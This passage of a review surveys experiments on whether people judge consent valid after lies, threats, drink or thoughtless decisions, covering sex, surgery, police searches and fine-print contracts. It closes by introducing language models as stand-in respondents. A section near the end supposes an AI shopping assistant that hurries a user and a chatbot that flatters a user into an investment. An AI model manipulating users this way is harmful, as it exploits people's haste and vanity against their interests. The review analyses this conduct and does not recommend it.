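| A man says he is unmarried (*Single*) | 100 | 77 | 27 |
| A man denies having a criminal record | 54 | 62 | 37 |
| A man denies having gone to community college | 57 | 73 | 32 |
| A man denies being bisexual | 50 | 90 | 19 |
| A man denies being in the country illegally | 51 | 87 | 22 |
| A man denies having served in the military | 47 | 82 | 25 |
| A man denies having HIV, and his partner contracts it | 52 | 49 | 42 |
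| A man denies having HIV, and his partner does not contract it | 48 | 54 | 42 |
| A surgeon says insurance will cover an operation | 97 | 67 | 40 |
| Police lie about what they are searching for | 58 | 82 | 25 |
| A researcher lies about the purpose of a study | 51 | 73 | 34 |
| A seller denies that a house has termites | 48 | 73 | 31 |

The two highest averages come from cases in which many readers would consider the deal-breaker prejudiced. In one, a woman who will not sleep with an illegal immigrant has said that such people should "go back to where they came from". Respondents may have felt that her refusal deserved less protection. But lack of sympathy cannot explain the whole pattern, because most respondents also thought that Ellen had consented, and her objection to sleeping with married men is hard to dislike.

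The cases about surgery, policing, research and property help rule out explanations that apply only to sex. A respondent convinced that Frank is not a rapist might infer that Ellen must have consented, or he might worry about prosecutors prying into private life. Neither thought is likely to affect how he judges a case about surgery.

In the surgical case, Marvin is considering an optional ankle operation that he would refuse if he had to pay for it himself. His doctor tells him that insurance will cover it, knowing that it won't, and Marvin agrees to the operation. Two-thirds of respondents rated his consent above 50, and 35 percent gave it the maximum rating. When Sommers made the patient a wealthy executive, the average rating was about the same, at 69.

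The police case follows *United States v. Harrison* (2011), in which officers looking for firearms falsely implied that they were looking only for drugs and bombs. A federal appeals court held that consent to the search was involuntary. In Sommers's version, two officers at Johnny's door say they are looking for drugs. He has none, but he keeps two illegal guns under his bed and would turn the officers away if he knew they were really looking for guns. He lets them in. Respondents rated his consent at 82, well above Marvin's.

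In the research case, Deborah will have a brain scan only if it serves an important cause, such as finding a cure for a serious illness. The investigator says he studies Alzheimer's disease, but he is really testing whether men are innately better than women at mathematical reasoning. In the house case, the buyers, Mr. and Mrs. Jones, ask the owner about termites. The house has a terrible infestation, but he denies it so that they will sign.

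In nearly all these cases, the deceived person is right about what will physically happen. Marvin expects an ankle operation and gets one. Johnny expects police officers to look around his apartment, and they do. The lies concern the price, the purpose or the other person's background, and lawyers would usually call such lies fraud in the inducement. Study 1 therefore cannot show that people think consent survives every kind of lie, and Sommers went on to test other kinds.

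### The HIV case

Sommers included an extreme case to see how low the ratings would go. Allison says she will not sleep with any man who has HIV. Rafael, who knows he is HIV-positive, tells her that he has been tested and is clean, and she agrees to sleep with him. When the vignette ended with Allison contracting the virus, the average consent rating was 49.

Most people had a firm opinion and disagreed with one another, so that number does not describe a typical respondent who was unsure. The standard deviation was 42, close to the 50 it would be if half the respondents had answered 0 and the other half 100. Sixty percent said the encounter was not rape, though some of them thought Rafael had committed a different crime. One suggested attempted murder or some kind of assault but insisted that Allison had willingly had sex. On this view, she agreed to the sex but not to the exposure, so the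 two require separate judgments.

Whether Allison caught the virus made no significant difference to the consent ratings. Sommers found the same when she varied the outcomes of other lies. In one case, a patient named Nicholas accepts a one-in-4,000 risk of infection. His doctor has told him the truth about that risk but lied about the insurance coverage. Respondents rated his consent at 71 if he developed an infection and at 68 if he did not.

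In another police case, officers promise to look only for weapons but then search a man's laptop. In one version they find child sexual abuse material that he made, and in the other they find a bootleg recording of a Broadway musical. Respondents rated how bad a person he was at 86 in the first version and 44 in the second, but their ratings of his consent, 72 and 78, did not differ significantly. If people had bent their judgments about consent to get the result they wanted, they would have had a strong reason to say that the child abuser consented.

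### Who answered

Sommers recruited most of her respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Its users are not representative of the American population. The median age of those who read *Single* was 29. To check her results, she gave five of the cases (*Single*, Marvin's operation, Johnny's search, the brain scan and the termites) to a sample that another company had recruited to match national demographics. After she excluded people who failed an attention check, 231 remained, with a median age of 47. In all five cases, most thought the deceived person had consented.

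Participants' ratings did not differ significantly among the five areas of life. Sommers takes this as evidence that the phenomenon is general, and the averages support her. But with 231 participants divided among five cases, each case had only about 46, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between, say, surgery and sex.

Age, gender, education, income and race did not consistently predict respondents' judgments. In several cases, people with more education saw less consent, and in several others, older people saw more. Sommers warns against giving these patterns much weight, because she ran many comparisons and about one in twenty would look significant by chance. All her respondents lived in the United States, so her results do not show whether people elsewhere think about consent the same way.

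Many ordinary people hold the canonical view and reject the "commonsense" idea that a deceived person gives real consent. Sommers estimates that between an eighth and a half of her respondents rejected that idea, depending on the case. They were usually outnumbered, but majorities of this size do not establish a shared concept.

### Deceived agreement compared with refusal

People could say that Ellen "consented" without giving the word any moral weight. But if they think a deceived person's yes changes what the other person may do, they should judge the act that follows less harshly than the same act after a no. Study 2 tested this prediction with two pairs of cases.

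In one pair, John has just come back from Miami, where he may have caught Zika, a virus that can cause severe birth defects and spread through sex. He and his girlfriend Emily have an established practice in which he asks the night before whether he may wake her by having sex with her. Emily says he may if he has been tested and is clean. In one version, John admits he hasn't been tested, and she says no. In the other, he falsely says he has tested clean, and she says yes. In both versions, he goes ahead the next morning. The unusual arrangement let Sommers describe a man who ignores a refusal without using physical force. Force would have made the two versions harder to compare.

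The 101 respondents rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 7. They agreed more that the encounter was consensual when John had lied (4.8) than when Emily had refused (2.6). They also agreed less that he had raped her (2.2 versus 4.5) and less that he should be punished for the sexual act (3.5 versus 4.9). By these measures, Emily's agreement made John's act seem less bad, even though he had obtained it by lying.

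Because some readers might still have imagined that Emily resisted in the version where she refused, Sommers wrote another pair of vignettes in which the victim is under general anesthesia. Sophia is about to have surgery on her left ankle, and her surgeon offers to correct a bunion on her right foot during the same operation. She wants this done only if her insurance covers it. In one version, the surgeon truthfully says that it won't, and she refuses, but he corrects the bunion anyway. In the other, he lies and says that it will, she agrees, and he corrects the bunion.

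Another 101 people judged this pair. On the scale from 0 to 100, they rated Sophia's consent at 42 when the surgeon had lied and at 8 when she had refused. When he had lied, they thought he deserved somewhat less punishment for operating against her wishes (5.0 versus 6.2 on the 7-point scale) and were more inclined to say that his offense was the lie and not the surgery (5.5 versus 3.8).

These results support a weaker claim than the one Sommers usually makes. Respondents clearly gave some weight to Sophia's agreement, even though she was deceived. But their average rating of 42 is below the midpoint of the scale, so on average they leaned towards saying that she had *not* consented.

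Sommers then asked respondents to imagine serving on a jury, and defined battery as intentionally touching someone without their authorization. Sixty percent voted that the surgeon had committed battery even though Sophia had said yes. If they followed the definition, they thought her yes had not authorized the operation. When she had refused outright, 69 percent voted that he had committed battery. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about fifty people in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference of this size. When the same people rated from 0 to 100 whether he had committed battery, the gap was wider, with ratings of 52 after a yes and 69 after a refusal, and was statistically significant.

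It is unclear why Sophia's consent seemed so much weaker than Marvin's, which averaged 67. Both patients agreed to optional surgery because a doctor lied about insurance. Sophia's case emphasizes that the surgeon operated "knowing that it will cost her out of pocket", and the surgery happens while she is unconscious for another procedure. Either detail might matter, or the two groups of respondents may have differed. A small change in the story can apparently move the average rating of a deceived patient's consent across the midpoint.

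The punishment ratings should also be read with caution. In the version where Sophia refused, the surgeon told her the truth about her insurance, yet respondents agreed strongly (6.0 out of 7) that he should be punished for lying to her. Some evidently used the question to express general disapproval of him, and they may have done the same with the question about operating against her wishes. The difference of more than a point on that question still suggests that respondents found the operation itself less objectionable when Sophia had agreed to it.

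### Lies compared with threats and drink

Another objection to the results is that respondents may have used "consent" to mean assent, which Ellen did give. The legal theorist Peter Westen, whom Sommers discusses, draws a similar distinction between factual and legal consent, and uses it to explain a Texas case. In 1992, a grand jury declined to indict a man who had broken into a woman's bedroom with a knife. Fearing for her life and her health, she had said she would submit if he wore a condom. Several jurors apparently took this as consent. Westen suggests that they may have answered the factual question of whether she had acquiesced, rather than the legal question the judge meant to ask.

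If Sommers's respondents were making the same mistake, they should also see consent when a person says yes because of a threat. In Study 3, each of 111 people read one of two stories about Kevin, who wants to sleep with Ann. In one, Ann has said she will not sleep with a married man, and Kevin, who is married, tells her he isn't. In the other, he threatens to spread an embarrassing secret of hers unless she sleeps with him. The average consent rating was 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat.

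Respondents did not see less consent in the blackmail case simply because they thought blackmail was worse. Sommers chose these two stories because a hundred other people in a pilot study had rated the lie and the threat about equally wrong, at 92 and 91. (They rated a man's lie about his job less wrong, at 65.) In Study 3 itself, respondents' ratings of how wrongly Kevin had behaved did not significantly predict their ratings of consent, and adjusting for wrongness narrowed the consent gap between the two stories only from 44 points to 43.

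Sommers also asked whether Ann had sex voluntarily. Respondents gave 85 after the lie and 33 after the threat, much like their answers about consent. When she asked whether Ann gave Kevin permission, the gap was far smaller, 82 against 57. As the word is commonly used, blackmailed people can apparently give permission of a sort without consenting. These results suggest that respondents treated consent as a matter of acting freely, and that most of them thought a lie does not take away freedom in the way a threat does.

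Their written comments fit this reading. Many pointed out that nobody had forced Ann, and that she could have said no to the married man or found out more about him. Those who read about the blackmail asked what choice she had. One respondent saw manipulation and consent as compatible, saying that Ann had willingly gone along with Kevin's plan in the story about his marriage and then adding, "He manipulated her." The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whom Sommers quotes, sees less difference between lies and threats than the respondents did, arguing that both make an action partly attributable to someone else.

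The comparison with blackmail has a weakness, because Ann never says yes in either story. Both end with "Under these circumstances, Ann sleeps with Kevin." Readers have to infer that she agreed, and they may imagine her agreeing more grudgingly in the blackmail story.

Another experiment, with 151 people, partly avoids this problem. Sommers added a third story, in which Kevin buys Ann drinks at a party until she slurs her words and can hardly stand, and she then explicitly agrees to sleep with him. Respondents rated how consensual the sex was on a 7-point scale, giving it 5.5 when Kevin had lied, 3.9 when Ann was drunk and 3.2 when he had blackmailed her. If they had taken "consent" to mean only saying yes, they should have rated the sex as equally consensual when Ann was drunk and when Kevin had lied.

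In the same experiment, agreement that Kevin had raped Ann averaged 1.8 for the lie, near the bottom of the scale, but more than 4 for both drink and blackmail. Respondents also thought the lie deserved less punishment. But they were not always more lenient than the law. In most American jurisdictions, obtaining sex by threatening to reveal a secret is not rape, yet respondents saw little consent in it.

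Sommers concludes that people do not just mean assent when they say "consent". Her evidence for this is good, but it is also compatible with the possibility that they mean wanting something at the time, which a deceived person typically does and a blackmailed person does not. Sommers tests this explanation with a different sort of lie.

### When the fine print contradicts the seller

One of Sommers's respondents wrote that a doctor had once lied to him about insurance coverage, as Marvin's doctor did. He thought he might have had grounds to sue, but he still believed he had agreed to the procedure of his own free will. If many people think this way, the ordinary concept of consent could discourage fraud victims from asserting their legal rights.

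Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, looked for this effect among consumers whom sellers tell one thing and who then sign, without reading it, a contract that says the opposite. A review of their article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives the example of a phone carrier that advertises an "unlimited" data plan but strictly limits it in the terms of service. Sometimes the sums are large. For more than two decades, the marketing company Vertrue sold memberships over the phone by promising a free or risk-free trial, then charged the cards of customers who had not cancelled in time. An Iowa court ordered it to pay nearly 30 million dollars.

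American law generally gives such customers a remedy. A written contract normally overrides what the parties said earlier, but this rule has an exception for fraud. All fifty states also have statutes against deceptive business practices, and many of these statutes do not require the customer to prove that the seller meant to deceive.

Furth-Matzkin and Sommers based their main vignette on a case that the Federal Trade Commission settled in 2015. William buys a car and enrolls in the dealer's payment plan. A salesperson tells him there are no fees and shows him a flyer for "No Fee Financing". The dealer actually charges $2.99 for every payment. The contract states this, but William signs it without reading it. He would not have enrolled if he had known about the fee. The researchers recruited 57 people on Mechanical Turk and 57 students and graduates at alumni reunions of Harvard and Yale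 law schools to judge the case. The table gives the average agreement with each statement on a 7-point scale, followed by the percentage who agreed.

| Statement | Laypeople | Legally trained |
|---|---|---|
| A court would probably require William to pay the fees | 5.7 (84%) | 4.4 (51%) |
| William consented to paying the fees | 4.8 (62%) | 3.5 (38%) |
| It is fair to require William to pay the fees | 3.3 (32%) | 2.8 (21%) |

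The two groups differed significantly on whether a court would enforce the fees and whether William had consented, but not on fairness. As with Frank and Ellen, laypeople could think that William had consented and still find his treatment wrong. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers describe the lay belief in his consent as strong, which seems exaggerated, since the average rating was less than a point above the midpoint. Laypeople were much surer that he would lose in court. Half of the lawyers and law students also expected a court to enforce the fees.

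The researchers acknowledge that people who attend Harvard and Yale reunions differ from Mechanical Turk users in many ways besides legal training, so the comparison cannot show that legal education changed anyone's mind. But it suggests that the people who write and interpret consumer law may misjudge how others will react to it.

In a second experiment, 100 laypeople read a similar story and wrote down what they would do in the customer's place. For some, the contract disclosed the fee, as William's did. For others, the seller told the same lie, but the contract did not mention the fee. Three people who did not know the hypothesis sorted the answers. When the fine print disclosed the fee, 73 percent of respondents said they would simply accept the situation, compared with 15 percent when it did not. Ten percent of the first group and 57 percent of the second mentioned legal action. Eight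 percent of the first group and 32 percent of the second mentioned complaining to the company or taking other steps outside the legal system.

These differences are large, although the respondents were only imagining what they would do. The researchers conclude that fine print also deters customers from warning others, but the evidence for this is thinner than their summary suggests. Only 10 percent of respondents with the fine print and 13 percent of those without it spontaneously mentioned doing something to damage the company's reputation.

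The seller told the lie in both versions, so the comparison also isolates the effect of the fine print from that of the lie. A third experiment, with 151 people, added a version in which the fine print disclosed the fee and the seller made no false promise about it. In the version of the article published in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2020, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers report that the lie had little effect on whether people thought the contract would be, or should be, enforced as written. They also found that telling people about consumer protection law changed how those people saw such contracts but did not fully undo the effect of the fine print.

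If the lie makes so little difference, much of the effect must come from the signature. Earlier research also suggests this. In an abstract reproduced on the blog of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan reports that most people see consent to standard terms as less meaningful than consent to negotiated terms. Yet Furth-Matzkin and Sommers cite the same work for the finding that people think it fair to hold customers to terms they have not read, even in an unreasonably long contract. In *Justifying Bad Deals*, Wilkinson-Ryan (2020) considers motives that could lead people to defer to written terms, including the comfort of believing that the world is just.

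Ellen knew she was agreeing to sleep with Frank but was wrong about a fact that mattered to her, whereas William did not know the fee existed and had heard there would be none. Respondents who say he consented to the fee may mean that he is responsible for what he signed. A belief in the authority of contracts cannot explain why most people think Ellen consented, because she signed nothing.

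## Experiments on why some lies seem to leave consent intact

Respondents saw much less consent when Kevin blackmailed Ann or got her drunk than when he lied to her. An explanation has to identify what a lie leaves in place that a threat or heavy drinking takes away. How common lies are doesn't explain the difference, since plying someone with drink in the hope of sex is, as Sommers points out, fairly common too. The difficulty of proving what a liar said doesn't explain it either. Sophia, the patient with the bunion, put nothing in writing whether she agreed to the operation or refused it, so her instructions would have been equally hard to prove in both cases, but respondents still saw more consent when she had agreed.

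Sommers takes three other explanations more seriously. Respondents may be blaming the victim, equating consent with wanting something at the time, or considering whether a lie is about the nature of the act.

### Blaming the victim

Many respondents wrote that the deceived person should have been more careful. One called Marvin "a big boy" who should have checked with his insurance company himself. Psychologists often explain such remarks by saying that people like to believe the world is fair, and an innocent victim threatens that belief, so they look for something the victim did wrong. Respondents might also have a more practical motive, since holding people to agreements they made because of a lie gives them a reason to check what they hear.

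Both explanations predict that people will see more consent when the victim could more easily have protected herself. Sommers objects that Ann could have avoided the blackmail by keeping her secret to herself, and could have drunk less at the party, yet respondents saw less consent in those stories. This is some evidence against both explanations, but Sommers did not ask respondents how much they blamed Ann in each story. Perhaps they thought trusting Kevin was more careless than accepting his drinks.

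Study 4 offers better evidence. Sommers gave each of 152 people one of three stories about Alexandra, who wakes up and says yes to sex with a man who has just got into her bed. In one story, she has spent the night with Mike, whom she is dating. While she sleeps, Mike goes out for coffee, and his identical twin Barry gets into bed and pretends to be him. In the other two stories there is no twin, and Barry is the man she has been dating. He goes out for coffee and comes back. The day before, Alexandra told him that she would not sleep with a man who had HIV (in one story) or a married man (in the other), and he lied about it.

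Respondents rated, on scales from 0 to 100, how far Alexandra had consented to sex with the man who got into her bed that morning and how far he had raped her. The table gives the average ratings and the standard deviation of the consent ratings.

| Barry's deception | Consent | Standard deviation | Rape |
|---|---|---|---|
| He pretends to be his twin brother | 26 | 39 | 73 |
| He denies having HIV | 46 | 39 | 34 |
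| He denies being married | 79 | 29 | 5 |

If judgments of consent depended on how easily Alexandra could have found out the truth, the twin would not be at the top of the table. She might have exposed him by talking to him for a minute, whereas Barry's HIV status was in confidential medical records. Defenders of the victim-blaming explanation can still reply that nobody expects to have to check who is in bed with her, so Alexandra was not careless. But then blame depends on which facts a person ought to check, and they would need to explain why she ought to check a man's marital status but not his identity.

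### Wanting it at the time

Another respondent wrote of Ann that "at that moment, given what she knew," she wanted to have sex with Kevin and chose to. Perhaps people think of consent as wholehearted wanting, which blackmail rules out and a lie usually does not. Consent would then depend more on how a person feels when she agrees than on whether she controls what happens to her body.

This explanation predicts that Alexandra consents to sex with the impostor, since she says yes to him as willingly as she does to the married man. But most respondents thought she did not consent, and most thought he had raped her. Ratings of her consent averaged only 26, but the standard deviation was 39, so respondents were far from unanimous and a few must have rated it very high.

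A defender of the explanation could say that Alexandra wanted to have sex with Mike, not Barry. That is true, but in the same sense Ellen never wanted to have sex with a married man. To say that Ellen wanted what she got and Alexandra did not, we have to decide which false beliefs change what a person wants, which is the question the appeal to wanting was supposed to settle.

### Importance or essence

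Legal writers give two explanations for why impersonation seems worse than other sexual lies. One, which fits Manson's distinction between strong and weak deal-breakers, is that a partner's identity matters more to most people than his marital status. The other, which underlies fraud in the factum, is that the partner's identity is part of the act, so the victim is wrong about the act itself. An Irish court used this idea in 1884 in the case of a man who had impersonated a woman's husband: "The person by whom the act was performed was part of its essence."

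Cases about sex make it hard to test these explanations against each other, because a partner's identity is both very important to people and arguably essential to the act. For Study 5, which the philosopher Joshua Knobe suggested, Sommers wrote three stories unrelated to sex that separate importance from essence. Each has one version with a *material lie*, about something the person cares a lot about, and another with an *essential lie*, about what the act or thing fundamentally is.

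In the medical story, Brett volunteers to sit still while a professor examines him in front of a class. He volunteers because he wants to make a difference, and he always gives priority to the activities that will have the most impact. In the version with the material lie, the professor tells him that the exam will teach the students something new, but once Brett is on stage, it turns out that they have already learned it. In the version with the essential lie, the professor says that he will examine Brett's abdomen but examines his ears instead.

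The second story is about Steve, who needs to spend a little more at a store to earn a free trip to Europe. He orders a 50-dollar toy, which he plans to give to a toy drive. In one version, the salesperson falsely tells him that the purchase counts towards the trip. In the other, the salesperson tells him that he is ordering a bicycle when the contract is for a camera.

In the third, Amber is getting a tattoo. In the material version, many of her clients belong to a religion that finds shoulder tattoos offensive. The tattoo artist tells her that her clients object to lower-back tattoos and gives her one on the shoulder, which offends them. In the essential version, he promises her the Japanese word for "wisdom" and gives her the Chinese word.

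Each of the 604 respondents read one of these six versions. They rated their agreement with the statement "There was consent in this situation" and guessed how much the fact in question mattered to the victim, both on 7-point scales. As Sommers intended, they thought the material lies concerned something that mattered more to the victim, yet they also saw *more* consent after those lies. The gap in consent was about the same in all three stories and far too large to be due to chance. After differences among the stories are set aside, the kind of lie accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in consent ratings. Much of the rest presumably reflects disagreement among respondents.

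The canonical view, as Dougherty presents it, supports the opposite verdicts. The lie about teaching invalidates Brett's consent if he would have refused to take part in a pointless exam. If he would have been just as happy to have his ears examined, the lie about his abdomen conceals no deal-breaker. Respondents, however, were more troubled by the lie about his abdomen. Sommers concludes that ordinary people apply one standard to everyone: a person must be right about certain basic features of an act, such as which part of his body someone will touch, and other features are secondary even if he cares about them more. She calls this standard "hegemonic, not pluralistic" and finds it hard to reconcile with the purpose of consent. We let a Jehovah's Witness refuse a blood transfusion because of what matters to him, even if he will die without it.

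In each story in Study 5, the essential lie was also the less important one, so the results show that essence outweighed importance in these cases. They do not show that importance is irrelevant, though Sommers writes as if they did. Testing whether importance matters at all would require comparing two lies of the same kind that differ only in how much the victim minds.

The results also have a simpler possible explanation. Brett agreed to one exam and the professor performed another, and Steve agreed to buy a bicycle but got a camera. Neither man agreed to what happened, so respondents could deny that he consented without having any view about deception. Alexandra did say yes to the man in front of her, so the twin story is a better test of whether people think a lie can invalidate an agreement. Amber's case is the least helpful because the two versions of her story differ in much more than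 the lie.

### How to tell what is essential

"Essence" explains nothing if we identify it by looking at the verdicts. It is circular to say that consent survives a lie about marriage because marital status is not essential to sex, if our only reason for calling it inessential is that consent survives the lie. The HIV case shows how easily this can happen. Respondents rated Alexandra's consent at 46, so we can say that a partner's health is partly essential. If they had rated it at 10, we could have said that exposure to a virus changes the nature of the act, and if they had rated it at 80, that a partner's health is a side issue.

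Study 5 avoids the worst of this problem because Sommers decided which lies were essential before she saw the answers. But she relied on her own judgment, and respondents rated only how much each fact mattered, not how essential it was. The theory needs a way to measure how essential a fact is without asking about consent.

In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) looks for an explanation in research on how people think about actions. Some cognitive scientists represent the structure of an action as an *act tree*, a diagram of how the things a person does are related. For example, a woman flips a switch, which turns on the light, which wakes her husband. Ordinary language gives clues to this structure. We say that she turned on the light by flipping the switch, but not that she flipped the switch by turning on the light. *The Mental Representation of Human Action*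 develops a series of such linguistic tests and first applies them to two classic moral dilemmas.

Sommers considers two such tests. The "by" test uses the kind of sentence just described, and the "basically doing" test uses what people say someone is basically doing. She reports that only the "by" test predicts which lies people think defeat consent.

The success of the "by" test supports the essence explanation, because a question about the word "by" does not mention consent. The "basically doing" test worked less well, which is harder to reconcile with that explanation, because what someone is "basically doing" sounds like a fair paraphrase of the essence of his act. Perhaps ordinary judgments of consent depend on how the parts of an action are connected, and "essence" is a misleading name for this.

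Even the "by" test may partly depend on moral judgment. Knobe's *Action trees and moral judgment* reports experiments in which people's moral judgments appear to change how they represent the action tree. If respondents are appalled by the impostor in Alexandra's bed, their disgust might affect how they describe what he did, and the test would then partly measure that disgust. Sommers's finding about Kevin, that ratings of wrongness did not significantly predict ratings of consent, makes this somewhat less worrying, but it comes from only two stories, neither of which involved an essential lie.

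### Having the capacity to decide and using it

A different approach is to ask what condition the person must be in when she agrees. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, distinguish having the capacity to make a decision from using it. A competent adult may, for example, agree to an operation on a whim. Many philosophers and medical ethicists think valid consent requires more than competence, and the researchers wanted to know whether ordinary people agree.

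Study 1 had nine versions, combining three decisions with three states of mind. The person agreed to surgery, sex after a date, or a police search of his home. In the surgery story, the patient is Marvin again, considering an ankle operation, but this time nobody lies to him. In one version, he is an intelligent adult who can weigh pros and cons and knows how to choose by his own values, and he does so. In another, he has the same abilities but says yes "without thinking things through even a little bit". In the third, he cannot weigh pros and cons at all and says yes just as thoughtlessly.

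The researchers recruited 450 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the 364 who passed the attention checks. Respondents rated three statements about consent on 7-point scales, including "Marvin's 'yes' didn't count as consent", and the researchers combined the answers into one score. They did the same in two more studies. The table gives the average scores, and higher numbers mean more consent.

| | Has the capacity and uses it | Has the capacity but doesn't use it | Lacks the capacity |
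|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (364 people) | 5.98 | 6.38 | 4.78 |
| Study 2 (384 people) | 6.15 | 5.93 | 5.21 |
| Study 3 (153 people) | 5.84 | 4.80 | 2.75 |

In Study 1, lacking the capacity lowered judged consent by more than a point, while failing to use it raised judged consent slightly. The researchers suspect that some respondents took the emphasis on Marvin's thoughtlessness as a hint that he had not consented, and answered more firmly to reject it. The pattern was the same for surgery, sex and searches.

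Respondents did not think the thoughtless decision was a good one. When asked whether saying yes was probably the right choice, they gave ratings of 5.05 for the careful person, 4.19 for the thoughtless one and 3.47 for the one who could not think it through. They therefore distinguished valid consent from a good choice, as DeGrazia and Millum do.

Lack of capacity also had a smaller effect than one might expect. Even when the person was "completely incapable" of weighing pros and cons, the average rating was 4.78, above the midpoint of 4. Most doctors would hesitate to operate on such a patient just because he said yes. The vignette doesn't say why he is incapable, and some respondents may have found his incapacity hard to imagine.

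Study 2 made the bad decisions more concrete. Marvin agreed to the surgery on impulse, under peer pressure, without getting the relevant information, or out of an irrational superstition. This time the researchers told respondents outright that surgery was wrong for him and that he would have refused had he decided properly. Respondents still did not attribute significantly less consent to him than when he had thought carefully and made the right choice. Because a significance test can miss a real difference, the researchers also compared how well the data fit an effect and no effect. The data fit no effect a little under three times as well, which they describe as weak evidence.

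Of the four failures, lack of information most resembles being deceived. When Marvin could have got important information and didn't, his consent score fell closer to that of the patient who lacked capacity. It did not differ significantly from that patient's score or from the careful patient's, so this may be noise. The researchers also suggest that people have absorbed the norm of informed consent in medicine, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison outside medicine.

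### Jessica's bracelet

Study 3 tested whether these judgments of consent affect what people think about anyone's rights. In its scenario, Jessica is in the hospital, recovering from a procedure, when Sam asks if he may sell her precious diamond bracelet. He wants the money and doesn't care what would make her happy. Depending on the version, she says yes after careful thought, without thinking although she is perfectly lucid, or while strong medication makes her unable to think. Sam suspects she will regret it, but he sells the bracelet online to Melanie, who knows none of this.

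Respondents judged whether Sam had acted wrongly and whether the bracelet now belonged to Melanie. They were told to assume that she could return it for a refund, so sympathy for an innocent buyer losing money should not have affected their answers. When Jessica had thought carefully, 81 percent said that Melanie was the rightful owner, compared with 57 percent when Jessica was lucid but thoughtless and 21 percent when Jessica was medicated.

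Most respondents who read about the lucid but thoughtless Jessica thus let Melanie keep the bracelet, although on average they thought Sam was wrong to sell it, rating the sale 2.43 on a scale where 7 meant morally acceptable. Their judgment about ownership is stronger evidence than a rating of the word "consent" alone, because it shows that people think a badly made decision can change who owns something. In a statistical analysis, judgments of consent accounted for the whole effect of Jessica's state of mind on judgments of ownership. But each respondent made both judgments about the same story, so the analysis cannot prove that one caused the other.

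Unlike the earlier studies, Study 3 found that failing to use a capacity lowered judged consent, by about a point. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers think this happened partly because respondents did not believe Jessica was as lucid as the story described. They rated her ability to decide rationally at 5.88 when she thought carefully and 4.96 when she did not, though both versions described her as equally lucid. One wrote that "it was obvious that she wasn't" in her right mind, and others said that surgery is exhausting. If people infer from a foolish decision that someone is incapable of a better one, her failure to think can lower judged consent indirectly.

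The researchers also suggest that careful thought may matter more when the person asking for consent seems to be exploiting or coercing the person giving it. The study cannot separate these explanations. It also lost about half its 303 participants, mostly because they failed attention checks, so the three groups may have ended up differing in ways that random assignment would normally prevent.

### Users who are hurried or flattered

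These findings suggest how people might judge someone whom an AI system rushes or flatters into agreeing. Suppose a shopping assistant truthfully tells a user that a discount ends in five minutes, and she subscribes without considering whether she wants the product. Or suppose a chatbot praises a user's judgment until he is too pleased with himself to ask questions, and he then accepts an investment it proposes. Both users are able to think the decision through but don't. If people judge them as they judged Marvin, they will say that both users validly consented, even if the choice was bad and the user would have refused after a minute's thought.

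The experiments set aside interference by other people, so applying them to AI persuasion requires inference. Nobody manipulated Marvin into ignoring the pros and cons. The version in which he gives in to peer pressure comes closest, but the researchers wrote it to vary his ability to resist, not the tactics of the person who wanted his agreement. If respondents learned that a system had deliberately caused a user's haste, they might see less consent, as the researchers' suggestion about exploitation implies. They might also decide that enough flattery or pressure takes away the capacity to decide, at least temporarily. Study 3 suggests they would condemn the persuader either way, because respondents condemned Sam for taking advantage of a thoughtless decision even though he had done nothing to cause it except ask.

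In another Jotwell review, the reviewer similarly suggests that the capacity finding explains how courts can hold customers to standard contract terms that they could have read, even though everyone knows they didn't. The reviewer urges caution in extending the results to contracts, and adds that psychological findings do not tell us directly what the law should be. Most Western legal systems, according to the reviewer, generally enforce such contracts but strike out many of their unfair terms. A legal system can therefore accept that a hurried customer consented and still limit what the seller gains.

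### Whether essence and capacity fit together

Demaree-Cotton and Sommers think their findings may partly explain why people see consent in cases of deception. Ellen, Marvin and the others could reason normally, and nobody forced them to believe the lie or prevented them from checking it. On this view, a lie affects what a person concludes but not the abilities that make the decision her own.

Capacity cannot fully explain these judgments, because Alexandra is just as able to think and decide when Barry impersonates his brother as when he hides his marriage. Essence is the best explanation so far for the difference between 26 and 79, but it is also incomplete. When Kevin gets Ann drunk, she presumably still knows that she is agreeing to sex, and with whom, but respondents saw less consent than when he lied. Neither idea explains the blackmail case, in which Ann is sober and knows exactly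 what she is agreeing to. To explain that case, we need the familiar requirement that nobody threatens her.

Together, these conditions would make a fairly simple account: a person consents if she is able to decide, knows what act she is agreeing to, and is not acting under threat. She is responsible for finding out any other facts. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defends a comparable view in philosophy, arguing that a person who gives valid consent has to understand only three things: that she is giving consent, how to exercise her right to give or refuse it, and what she is asked to consent to. A person without the capacity to decide might well fail to understand the first two, and an essential lie would keep her from understanding the third. But this is a theory of what valid consent requires, and it does not establish which facts ordinary people count as part of what someone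 is asked to consent to.

Responsibility might connect the conditions. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suggest that people may regard consent as valid only if the person who gives it is responsible for the decision. We tend not to hold people responsible for choices they could not think about, made under threat, or did not know they were making. On this view, Ellen chose to sleep with Frank and took his word about his marriage, whereas Alexandra never chose to sleep with Barry. This would also allow a more charitable reading of the comments about checking the facts. Respondents who said Marvin should have called his insurer may have meant that the decision was his to make, not that he deserved what he got.

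The combined account fits most of the results, but it does not explain why respondents saw so much less consent in Sophia's case than in Marvin's. Both patients were able to decide, knew which operation they were agreeing to, and faced no threat.

None of these experiments varied both capacity and the kind of lie. A new experiment could do so with the story of Jessica's bracelet. Sam would lie to her either about the price he expects or about which bracelet he is going to sell, and Jessica would be either lucid or medicated. If the combined account is right, most people should say that she consented when she is lucid and the lie is about the price, but not in the other three versions.

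## Language models judging the same cases

The experiment with Jessica's bracelet would need several hundred human respondents, and each further question about consent would need several hundred more. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, asked language models instead in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025). Many legal rules depend on what a reasonable person would think, but judges usually have to guess. Arbel hopes that they could consult a language model about ordinary judgments much as they consult a dictionary about ordinary meanings.

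If a model can predict whether ordinary people would say that a user consented, an AI developer could build the ordinary concept of consent into a system without polling anyone. But the model would have to predict the verdict correctly in a single case, not just which of two lies people think is worse.

### Model sessions as experimental subjects

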